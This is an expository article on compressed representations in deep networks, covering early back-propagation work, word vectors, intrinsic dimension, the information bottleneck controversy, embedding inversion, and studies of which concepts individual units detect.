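# Compressed representations in deep networks: abstract features in intermediate layers and the structure of word vectors

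## What a learned representation is

In a neural network, a representation is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that the network has computed from its input at some point in its computation. A photograph enters the network as pixel values, and a sentence enters as a sequence of numbers that stand for words. A few steps later, the network has turned each into a vector that no programmer designed. Many of these vectors can still be interpreted. For example, a vector's position along some line through the vector space may track the topic of a text, the gender of a noun or the date of an event. Work on such representations goes back to cognitive science and information retrieval in the 1980s, and now covers image classifiers, word vectors and the large language models behind chatbots.

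### Layers, weights and training

A network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one vector into another. In the version that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described, a layer is a row of units. Unit j takes the outputs yᵢ of the units below it, multiplies each by a weight wⱼᵢ and adds up the results:

xⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢ wⱼᵢ

The unit then passes this total, xⱼ, through a fixed S-shaped curve, yⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−xⱼ)), which keeps the output yⱼ between 0 and 1. Newer networks use other functions, but these must also be nonlinear, because a chain of linear layers is equivalent to one linear layer. The layers between input and output are called hidden or intermediate layers, and the numbers they output are called activations.

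Training changes the weights. It needs a loss, a single number for how wrong the network is, and the 1986 version was half the sum of squared differences between actual outputs y and desired outputs d, over all examples:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

The derivative ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the loss E rises as the weight w increases. Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w. Back-propagation computes these derivatives efficiently by applying the chain rule backwards from the output layer, which takes about as much computation as running the network forwards once.

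The loss is defined only on the network's outputs. *Moving boundaries* (2024), an appreciation of the physicist John Hopfield, uses the example of images paired with their correct names to explain that such pairs do not in themselves show how to set the connections among hidden units. The learning procedure must determine when a hidden unit should be active, which, Rumelhart and colleagues wrote, "amounts to deciding what these units should represent."

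In their smallest example, six input units are each on or off, and the output should be on only if the pattern is symmetrical about its middle. No single input gives any evidence about symmetry, so a network without a hidden layer cannot do the task. A network with two hidden units learned a solution after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. Each hidden unit gives mirror-image positions equal and opposite weights, so a symmetrical pattern sums to zero and leaves both units off. The weights on each side are in the ratio 1:2:4, so only the exact mirror image of a half can cancel it. Any other pattern turns on one hidden unit, which turns off the output. The network has therefore learned two units that detect asymmetry, a feature that none of its input units represents.

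### One image and one sentence

An image classifier might take a colour photograph 224 pixels on a side and assign it one of a thousand labels. The input is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of each pixel. In the first layer, small grids of weights slide across the picture, and each produces a large activation wherever the patch under it matches its pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Each later layer does the same to the maps of activations from the layer before, and the maps usually become coarser and more numerous. Near the end, the network averages each map over the whole picture to get one vector of perhaps two thousand numbers. A final table of weights turns this vector into a thousand scores, and the highest score gives the label. Researchers can read the activations at any of these stages to study what the network encodes.

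Language models mostly use another design, the transformer. To process the sentence "The smallest puppy of the litter chewed litter in the park," the model's software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token in a table. The token's row in the table is its embedding, a vector whose position among the other vectors reflects use or meaning. A simpler method gives each word its own dimension, but for most languages this requires vectors of 100,000 numbers or more, nearly all of them zero. Embeddings use far fewer dimensions, but Dev (2020) points out in *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* that nobody knows any longer what a particular dimension stands for.

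Both occurrences of "litter" fetch the same row, although one means puppies and the other rubbish. Teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh use the same word to show what static word vectors, which stay the same in every context, leave out. The transformer repairs this in its later layers. It keeps a running vector for each token, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back in, so that after L layers the stream r is simply a sum of the embedding e and all the outputs o so far:

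r = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_L

Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention layers move information between tokens. For example, one might carry information from "puppy" into the vector of the first "litter" and from "chewed" into the vector of the second, after which the two vectors differ. An MLP works on each token's vector separately and resembles the small networks of 1986. What one layer adds stays in the running vector unless a later layer subtracts it. After the last layer, an "unembedding" table turns the running vector into a score for every token that could come next. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, and in large models the running vector can be tens of thousands of numbers wide.

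### The geometry, in two dimensions

Suppose that a network has assigned four months the two-number vectors in this table. The numbers are invented.

| Month | Vector | Position along the diagonal | Nearest point on the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | (3, 1) | 2.83 | (2, 2) |
| August | (1, 3) | 2.83 | (2, 2) |
| January | (−3, −1) | −2.83 | (−2, −2) |
| February | (−1, −3) | −2.83 | (−2, −2) |

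The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For July and August it is 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6, and for July and January it is −10. The dot product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, so researchers often divide it by the two lengths (here √10 each). The result is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 0.6 for July and August, −1 for July and January, which point in opposite directions, and 0 for any two vectors at right angles. Doubling July to (6, 2) doubles its dot product with August but leaves the cosine at 0.6.

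A direction is a line through the space, such as the diagonal. Each month's position along the diagonal is its dot product with a vector of length 1 pointing that way, about (0.71, 0.71). Both summer months of the northern hemisphere are at 2.83 and both winter months are at −2.83. A feature is a property of the input that a representation encodes. It is linearly encoded if position along some direction tracks it, as position along the diagonal tracks the season here. Each coordinate alone mixes the season with the difference between neighbouring months.

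The diagonal is also the first principal component of the four vectors, the direction along which they vary most. The squared positions add up to 32 along the diagonal and 8 along the perpendicular, so the diagonal accounts for 80 per cent of the variation. The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions they occupy, and these four have rank two. Moving each month to the nearest point on the diagonal reduces the rank to one. The vectors then no longer distinguish July from August, but they still encode the season.

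Transformers give researchers a further reason to look for directions rather than single coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior, so no individual coordinate has a special status. Researchers usually find a direction with a linear probe, a simple linear model trained to predict a property, such as the season, from a network's activations.

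### Hinton's family trees

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) gave an early demonstration of readable features in a small network. It used two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. Twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew, gave 104 facts about the people in them. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin has-aunt", the network had to name the relative. When two answers were right, as with Colin's two aunts, it had to give both.

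Hinton deliberately kept hints about similarity out of the input by giving each person one unit, which was on for that person and off for everyone else. The dot product between any two people was therefore zero, and an English grandfather was no more similar to his wife than to an Italian child. The 24 person units fed into a layer of only six units, and the 12 relationship units fed into another layer of six. A central layer of 12 units combined the two groups, and another layer of six led to the 24 possible answers. The mapping from the person units to their six-unit layer would now be called an embedding table, with six numbers per person.

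After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the facts, Hinton looked at the weights into the six person units. Unit 1 separated the English from the Italians. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same vector as the Italian in the same place on the tree. Unit 2 encoded generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate activation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family, although the training facts contain no word for generation or branch.

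Such units are useful for inferring the answer. If person 1 belongs to the oldest generation and the relationship is "husband", the answer belongs to the oldest generation too. A unit in the central layer that combines these two conditions helps with many facts, including facts outside the training set. Hinton called this a micro-inference. He tested the network on the four facts he had held back, in two runs from different random starting weights, and it got four right in one run and three in the other. The article in *Nature* on the same network mentions only that it generalised correctly to all four. Eight test answers are few, but they are stronger evidence than eight answers would usually be, because simple correlation would have favoured wrong answers. In training, the first person of each held-out fact had appeared with other answers and never with the correct one.

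None of the six person units encoded sex, which a human would probably list first among facts about relatives. Hinton thought this was probably because every relationship word in the set already fixes the sex of the answer ("aunt" can only be a woman), so the sex of person 1 adds nothing. One of the six relationship units encoded only the sex of the answer. He expected that including a word like "spouse" would create more pressure to encode the sex of person 1. On this account, what a layer encodes depends on what helps with the task, so it can omit even an obvious property.

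This small network raises a question that recurs throughout the later work, which is why networks learn readable features that nobody built into them. Hinton could say that representing generation and family branch made the regularities of the domain easy to express. But he had no general theory of how a set of examples ought to be generalised, and wrote that without one he could only show sensible results in particular domains.

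Hinton inspected his units by eye and named three of the six. He had made all weights decay slightly after each step so that the remaining ones would be easier to interpret. He suggested that one can list the people for whom a unit is active instead of claiming that it means "old", which avoids awkward questions about whether the network understands what old means. Such a list is a fact about the network, but it takes further evidence to show whether "generation" is the right name for a unit and how much the network's answers depend on that unit.

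### From documents to word vectors

R&D World reported that Hinton has since described large language models as descendants of this "little language model". *A History of Large Language Models* (Gundersen, 2025) also starts with distributed representations, the patterns of activity over many units that the 1986 papers discussed. But a method without a neural network also produced similar vectors.

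Latent semantic analysis starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each document. Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990), in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, wanted a search engine that could find relevant documents even when they used different words from the query. They split the table X into three matrices, X = TSD′, where S holds the strengths of the components in decreasing order, and kept only the strongest 50 to 100 components. The result is the closest table of that rank to the original, measured by squared error, and it gives every word and document a short vector.

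Deerwester and colleagues' worked example uses nine titles of technical memoranda, five on human-computer interaction and four on graph theory. The words "human" and "user" never appear in the same title, so their dot product in the raw table is zero. When the table is reduced to two dimensions, the query "human computer interaction" has a cosine of at least 0.9 with all five relevant titles, including two that share no words with it, and with none of the other four. They chose the titles so that two dimensions would be enough. They called the components "artificial concepts" and did not try to interpret them, because their only goal was retrieval.

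In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) applied Hinton's approach to ordinary text. Their network predicted the next word from the few words before it, and training adjusted a vector of 30 to 100 numbers for each of some 17,000 words together with the rest of the weights. Words in similar roles should end up with similar vectors, so that training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" also raises the probability of "A dog was running in a room". They also tried using the principal components of word co-occurrence counts as fixed vectors, and reported that this did not work. That seemed to favour learning the vectors over computing them from counts.

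Word2vec made word vectors quick to learn. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, 2013) reported learning good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day, with a training task that amounts to predicting which words occur near each other. A follow-up, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), reported that the vectors capture a large number of precise syntactic and semantic relationships, again without anyone labelling them. The model uses only a table of vectors and dot products between them, with no S-shaped curve in its hidden layer, which makes it closer to the matrix arithmetic of 1990 than to Hinton's five layers.

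## What it means for a representation to be compressed

The short word vectors of Deerwester and colleagues and the six-unit layer in Hinton's network are compressed in the everyday sense of using fewer numbers. Researchers also call a representation compressed when its vectors lie near a thin curved surface, when it no longer distinguishes some inputs from others, or when it can be written as a short code. These properties can occur separately, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. For example, a single number with enough decimal places can distinguish every image in a dataset, while a vector of a thousand numbers may depend only on whether the image shows a cat.

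### Fewer numbers and lower rank

The most obvious measure is the number of units in a layer. The rank can be lower, but a trace of noise in every direction is enough to raise it to the maximum. The participation ratio avoids this by giving more weight to directions along which the vectors vary more. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix), then

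PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

For eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 2, although the rank is three. Three equal eigenvalues would give 3, and a single nonzero one would give 1. The four months in the earlier example have a participation ratio of about 1.5. Another common rule counts the components needed to cover 90 per cent of the variance. For eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, this gives three, because the first two components cover only 83 per cent, so the dimension depends on the rule. Low rank is the most important kind of compression for word2vec.

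### Intrinsic dimension

A wire bent into a helix extends in all three directions of space, so its points have rank three. But its intrinsic dimension is 1, because one number, the distance along the wire, is enough to locate any point on it. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the data lie, and it can depend on scale. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a sheet of paper. The sheet has three dimensions at the scale of its molecules but two at the scale of someone writing on it, however crumpled the sheet is.

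For a network, nobody knows the surface in advance, and researchers have only a sample of points from it, such as the activations for a few thousand images. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, used an estimator that needs only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If these distances are r₁ and r₂, the estimator takes their ratio μ = r₂/r₁. On a surface of dimension d, the number of points within a distance r grows as rᵈ, from which it follows that μ exceeds a value x with probability x⁻ᵈ. On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points. In ten dimensions this happens for about one point in a thousand, because there is so much more room just beyond the first neighbour. The value of d that best fits N observed ratios is

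d = N / Σᵢ ln μᵢ

The method works even when the data are curved or unevenly sampled, because it only requires the density of points to be roughly constant out to each point's second-nearest neighbour. With limited data it underestimates dimensions above about 20, so Ansuini and colleagues treat their larger estimates as lower bounds. They also repeated the estimate on random subsets, whose points are further apart, to check that it did not depend much on scale.

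They first adapted VGG-16, an image classifier, to 1,440 pictures of 40 computer-generated objects. Its fourth pooling layer has about 100,000 units, but the representations there had an intrinsic dimension of about 19. They then examined 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, measuring the dimension separately for each of seven categories. In the VGG and ResNet families, the dimension rose to between 100 and 120 at 20 to 40 per cent of the way through the network, then fell towards the output, where it was often around ten. That is about what one would expect, because ten yes-or-no coordinates can distinguish a thousand categories.

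The estimates for the last hidden layer come from a larger sample of about 2,000 training images from all categories. The intrinsic dimension ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in the older AlexNet, in layers of 512 to 4,096 units. Across the 14 networks, its correlation with the error rate on new images was 0.94, so networks with lower dimensions tended to make fewer errors. These networks also differ in depth and design, so the correlation does not establish that lowering the dimension would improve a given network. In a second experiment, which comes closer to a controlled comparison, a small network was trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels. It fitted its training set perfectly, although it could learn nothing that would apply to new images. Its intrinsic dimension grew in the later layers, whereas it decreased when the same network was trained on the correct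 labels.

Linear measures did not capture most of this compression. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, it took about 200 principal components to cover 90 per cent of the variance, although the intrinsic dimension was about 18. This suggests that the representations lie on a strongly curved surface. The number of components changed across the layers in much the same way in trained and untrained networks, while the intrinsic dimension stayed nearly constant across the layers of untrained networks and rose and then fell in trained ones.

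The intrinsic dimension can rise at first even in a network that compresses its input. Ansuini and colleagues proposed that this happens because raw images vary mostly in ways that do not matter for the label, such as brightness, and this variation stretches the data along a few directions. To test this, they added a large random brightness to each digit image. Differences in brightness then dominated the distances between images, and the intrinsic dimension of the input fell from about 13 to 3. The small network, which had shown no initial rise on the original digits, now showed one, and it still classified about 98 per cent of new images correctly. A rise in dimension can therefore mean that a network is removing an irrelevant feature.

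Recanatesi and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in two other networks with two other estimators, although their convolutional layers (those with sliding grids of weights) increased the local dimension even before training. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, compared eleven datasets. On average, the dimension peaked 57 per cent of the way through the network for natural images and 35 per cent for medical ones, and for prostate scans it peaked almost immediately. With a different estimator and two-way classification tasks, they found a peak dimension of only about 39 for ImageNet, so the shape of the curve is better established than its height. A later section describes how dimension changes with depth in language models.

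### Lost information

A representation can also be compressed in the sense that it no longer determines which input produced it. Information theory measures uncertainty by the entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. Eight equally likely inputs have an entropy of 3 bits, since three yes-or-no questions identify one of them. Suppose that a layer T sends four of the inputs to one vector and the other four to a second vector. Someone who knows the vector still faces four equally likely inputs, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

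I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit

The layer keeps 1 of the 3 bits, whether its two vectors have one entry each or a thousand. If it instead placed the eight inputs at eight different points on a line, it would keep all 3 bits in one dimension.

The data-processing inequality restricts what a network can do with this information. If a network computes each layer only from the one before it, then for input X, label Y and layers T₁, T₂ and so on,

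H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

No layer can have more information about the input or the label than the layer before it. In a transformer, this limit applies to the vectors of all tokens together. Attention can add information about "chewed" to the vector for "litter", but only because another token's vector in the previous layer already contained that information.

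Depth can make information easier for a later step to extract. In the symmetry task of Rumelhart and colleagues, the two hidden units add no information to the inputs, but they allow the output unit to get the answer from a weighted sum. Mutual information does not measure this gain, because it stays the same under any invertible transformation, including one that scrambles the inputs at random.

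### Description length

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to write it in an agreed code so that a reader can reconstruct it. A string of a thousand alternating zeros and ones has a short description ("01, 500 times"), while a thousand coin tosses need about a thousand bits. A table that gives 1,000 words 100 numbers each has 100,000 entries. If its rank is five, two smaller tables with 5,500 entries in total reproduce it exactly.

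Entropy is related to description length. For example, the best code for the eight inputs above uses 3 bits per input, and the best code for their two groups uses 1. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) interprets the information that a layer keeps about the previous one as its minimal description length. This counts the bits in the messages but not the bits needed to write down the code itself, which for a neural network would include its weights. A layer could therefore have a short description in this sense even if the network that produced it took billions of bits to store.

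### The information bottleneck argument

Tishby and Zaslavsky went on to propose that losing information is what allows deep networks to generalise, that is, to perform well on new examples. Their argument begins with the observation that most of the information in an input is irrelevant to its label. A photograph of a cat contains a great deal about the carpet and the lighting. The ideal representation would keep everything that bears on the label and as little else as possible. Since this ideal usually cannot be reached exactly, they express it as a trade-off, which a representation T makes as well as possible if it minimises

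I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The number β sets how many bits about the input it is worth keeping for one bit about the label.

Tishby and Zaslavsky cite a bound on how far the label information measured on n training examples can exceed the true value. The bound grows in proportion to K/√n, where K is the number of states the representation can take. They replace K with 2^I(X;T), so each further bit kept about the input doubles the bound. For the raw input, the bound is far too large to guarantee anything, and they conclude, "Compression is thus necessary for generalization."

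That conclusion is stronger than the bound supports. The bound limits the worst-case error, which shows that compression is one way to limit error, but a network without this guarantee may still generalise. Tishby and Zaslavsky also saw no reason to believe that existing training methods would reach the optimal trade-off. Experiments were needed to find out whether networks lose information as they learn.

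Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that the layers of a deep network compress their input during training. They trained networks with up to seven layers, narrowing from 12 units to 2, to give a yes-or-no label to patterns of 12 binary inputs. There are only 4,096 such patterns, so they could run them all through the network. The units used the tanh function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. To measure information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated two patterns as indistinguishable to a layer if each unit's output fell into the same bin for both.

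On average across 50 networks, the layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the training data, then lost information about the input over the thousands of passes that followed. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this second phase, called compression, to stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each change of the weights from a small random batch of examples. After about 350 passes, the random differences between the batches' gradients became larger than the average gradient. They argued that the weights then changed almost at random within the limits set by the training error, which removed details of the input that the labels did not require. They thought this was largely why deep networks avoid overfitting. However, when they trained on only 5 per cent of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the label.

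### Objections and replies

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the two phases with the original code, then replaced tanh with the widely used function ReLU, which outputs max(0, x). Information about the input then rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU when measured with another method.

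"On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" (Saxe et al., 2018) explains the compression phase using a single hidden unit that multiplies its input by a weight w. While w is small, the outputs of a tanh unit crowd around zero and fall into a few of the bins used to measure information. As w grows, they spread over more bins and the measured information rises. When w is very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so only two bins are in use and about 1 bit remains. A ReLU unit sends half of the inputs to zero, but its positive outputs have no upper limit and keep spreading as w grows. On this account, the compression phase appears because training makes the weights larger until the tanh units saturate.

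Saxe and colleagues also questioned the role of randomness. When they trained the networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes the random choice of examples, the tanh networks compressed just as before. Compression also did not track generalisation. Some linear networks generalised well without compressing, while tanh networks trained on 30 per cent of the data compressed and still overfitted. A further experiment supported part of the original intuition. It used a linear network with 100 inputs, 70 of which had no bearing on the answer. The network's information about those 70 grew and then fell during training, although its total information about the input did not fall. This fall happened while the network was learning the relevant inputs, not in a separate phase.

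*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) raised a more basic problem with the earlier experiments. In a network without noise whose activation function always increases, as tanh does, two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations. The mutual information between 4,096 input patterns and any layer is therefore 12 bits throughout training, and for continuous inputs it is infinite. The curves in the earlier papers could not have shown mutual information falling, but they did show more patterns landing in the same bins, which happens when the representations form tight clusters.

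Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to the hidden layers so that the mutual information could change. The noise makes nearby activations hard to tell apart, so mutual information falls when they move closer together. In the tanh network it rose and fell, and it fell as inputs with the same label gathered into clusters. A constraint on the weights that kept most units from saturating removed both the clusters and the compression, and test accuracy was 98 per cent instead of 97. This agrees with Saxe and colleagues' claim that good generalisation does not require compression. Goldfeld and colleagues disagreed with them about whether compression requires a saturating function, because they built a small network without one that did compress.

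They also examined a noiseless network that classifies handwritten digits. Even when they recorded only whether each unit was positive or negative, almost every one of 10,000 images produced a unique pattern in every layer. Yet in the last two layers, images of the same digit were clearly closer together than images of different digits. The network had clustered its inputs while keeping nearly all the information that distinguished them.

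Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby rejected the criticism from Saxe and colleagues during the review of the 2018 paper. According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby accused Saxe and colleagues of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and supplied a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression phase. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) supported Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, finding that fixed-width bins underestimate compression in ReLU networks and that bins adapted to the activations reveal more of it. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of such studies, calls estimating input information in a deterministic network "problematic, if not futile."

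Lorenzen and colleagues avoided having to estimate mutual information by training networks whose activations could take only 256 values. Each layer then has a finite number of states, so its mutual information with the dataset can be computed exactly. They found compression in the output layer in every experiment. The only hidden layer that showed it was the last one in the tanh network, and no hidden layer in the ReLU networks did. Wider networks had so many possible states that they lost no information even at this low precision. The original observation was therefore more than an effect of binning, but it does not hold for all deep networks, so compression cannot be the general explanation of why they generalise.

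Random noise in training might still compress a representation in another sense, by lowering its dimension. Recanatesi and colleagues modelled the noise as acting on the output weights and showed that, on average, it adds a penalty on the size of the hidden activations. The penalty shrinks activations along directions that do not affect the output, which lowers the dimension of the representation. Their analysis covers a two-layer network. Because it concerns dimension, the failure to find a general loss of information is not evidence against it.

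### Recovering the input

There is now direct evidence that a language model's hidden vectors can keep the whole input. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that a transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that it gives any two different prompts different hidden states at the last token. They treat the distance between the two states as a function of the model's weights. Because the operations in a standard transformer are sufficiently smooth, this distance is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only for a set of choices with probability zero. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore also give them different states with probability one, and this remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps.

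The theorem concerns lost information, and it assumes exact arithmetic. On a real computer, two states could differ by less than the machine can represent, so the same paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, which found no two prompts with the same state. It also gives an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its hidden states one token at a time, by testing which next token would produce the observed state. These results are compatible with a low intrinsic dimension, just as the points on a wire are all different even though one coordinate is enough to locate each of them.

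Sentence embeddings, which turn a whole passage into one vector for use in search, often retain enough information to recover the exact wording of a short passage. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct text from its embedding. The model generates a candidate text, computes its embedding, compares this with the target and revises the text, over several rounds. It recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages exactly. The vector is easily large enough to hold this information, since 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 take at most 480 bits to specify, while an embedding of 768 32-bit numbers occupies 24,576 bits. A follow-up by Morris and colleagues, *Language Model Inversion*, recovered hidden prompts from the probabilities that a model assigned to the next token, though only 27 per cent of them exactly.

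The 2023 paper also tested a defence, and found that adding a small amount of random noise to the embeddings made the text much harder to recover but barely affected search. Much of the exact wording must therefore depend on small differences between vectors, while search relies on coarser similarities that the noise mostly preserves.

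## What makes a feature abstract, and how that changes with depth

A common account of image classifiers is that features become more abstract with depth, with early layers detecting edges, middle layers detecting parts such as eyes and wheels, and late layers detecting whole objects. An abstract feature is invariant, which means it stays the same when surface details of the input change, for example when a dog turns its head or walks into the shade. Researchers also associate abstraction with composition, where the network builds the feature from simpler ones, and with reuse, where the feature helps with tasks the network was not trained on.

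A feature can have one of these properties without the others. Hinton's unit for generation is invariant to nationality, but the network does not build it from simpler features, because the unit's only inputs are the 24 units that stand for individual people.

### Three hard cases

A unit that detects the texture of fur responds to a photograph of a dog and keeps responding when the dog moves or a cat replaces it, but it does not respond to a pencil drawing of a dog. It is therefore invariant as a fur detector but not as a dog detector, so a claim of invariance has to specify both the property and the changes under which the unit still detects it. Photographs rarely distinguish the two kinds of detector, since most photographs of dogs show fur. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) warn that a fur detector and a dog-body detector could be highly correlated but importantly different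 features. The fur detector could still pass the other two tests, because a network can build it from short lines at similar angles and use it to recognise many animals.

A memorised label is a harder case. In the experiment with shuffled labels described earlier, a network learned to give the label "7" to an arbitrary list of handwritten digits. Its output for "7" is high for every image on the list, although the images may have nothing visible in common. On the training images, this looks like extreme invariance. The network also computes this output from earlier layers, but that is true of every output, so composition means little unless someone can identify the simpler features and show how the weights combine them. The memorised label clearly fails the test of reuse, because it provides no information about new images. For the same reason, tests of invariance need inputs from outside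 the training set.

The third case is a unit that responds to a photograph of a person, a drawing of them and their written name. These inputs share almost no pixel patterns, so the unit easily passes the test of invariance. Researchers have found units like this, and their invariance turned out to cause errors.

### Seeing what activates a unit

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and looked for the patterns that activated its units. For each unit they examined, they took the nine strongest activations in a separate set of images and traced each one back to the pixels. To do this, they set all other activations in the layer to zero and ran the layers in reverse with the same weights. Pooling can't be reversed exactly because it keeps only the largest activation in each small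 region, so they recorded the position of each maximum and put the value back there. The result is an image of the structures that contributed to the activation.

Units in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 units responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and layer 4 units to dog faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 units responded to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. The method showed that one layer 5 unit was responding to the grass behind the objects in its nine image patches, which otherwise seemed to have little in common. Someone who had looked only at the patches could easily have mislabelled the unit.

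Zeiler and Fergus also tested invariance directly by shifting, scaling and rotating five images. Small changes strongly affected the first layer's activations but had much less effect near the top. The output was stable under shifts and changes of scale, but generally not under rotation, except for objects that look similar when rotated. To test whether the features could be reused, they kept the trained layers and retrained only the final classifier on two other collections of labelled images, beating the best published results on both.

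Another method, usually called feature visualisation, creates an image instead of selecting one. It uses back-propagation to compute how a unit's activation changes with each pixel, then repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the activation until the image activates the unit strongly. Zeiler and Fergus objected that such an image does not show which changes to the input the unit ignores. Olah and colleagues therefore use it together with real examples. Every part of the synthetic image is there because it raised the activation, so the image shows what causes the unit to activate, while the real examples show what activates it in practice.

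### Counting concept detectors

Both methods rely on a person to name what they see. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a score. They assembled a dataset of images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, they chose a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5 per cent of image positions. They then compared the region M where the unit was above its threshold with the region L that people had marked for a concept:

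IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

This ratio, the intersection over union, is the area the regions share divided by the area they cover together. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the ratio is 50/150, or 0.33. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its best ratio was above 0.04. This is a low threshold, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8 per cent of each one's area. They reported that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not how networks rank.

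In AlexNet, colour and texture detectors dominated the first two layers, and more detectors of objects and parts appeared in the fifth and last convolutional layer. The automatic labels for units were also more reliable in the fifth layer. Among units that people could already interpret, human raters accepted 71 per cent of the labels in that layer but only 37 per cent in the first, where the dataset's colours and textures did not describe most units well.

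Bau and colleagues also randomly rotated the activation space of the last convolutional layer. A later layer could undo the rotation, so no information was lost, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Individual units in this network therefore match more concepts than random directions do, a special status that individual coordinates of a transformer's residual stream lack. The rotated network can still classify images exactly as well as the original, so accuracy doesn't depend on having readable units.

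Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied a similar method to VGG-16, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. These are the counts of distinct concepts for two of its late layers:

| Type of concept | Third-to-last convolutional layer | Last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 28 | 51 |
| Object parts | 25 | 22 |
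| Materials | 9 | 12 |
| Colours | 8 | 8 |

The number of object concepts nearly doubles, but the other kinds remain. Both layers have units for parts and objects, and the last layer still has units for eight colours. An earlier study of AlexNet-style networks, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), also found that the share of part detectors peaked before the last layer in a network trained on ImageNet.

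VGG-16 was trained to label scenes, and none of the labels names an object. One of its units still became an airplane detector, presumably because airplanes help to identify airfields and hangars. The unit's overlap with airplanes in scene photographs was only 9 per cent, but a simple threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The unit can therefore be reused on images and labels that the network was never trained on.

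Some evidence suggests that the same network recognises scenes by combining simpler features. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. When the researchers set these units to zero, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. Removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5 per cent, close to chance, while accuracy over all scenes hardly changed. Units that were important for many kinds of scene also tended to match a concept more closely, which made them easier to interpret.

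The training task, as well as depth, affects which concepts appear. Bau and colleagues compared networks of the same or similar design and found that those trained without human labels, for example to add colour to black-and-white pictures, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors because it never received colour as input.

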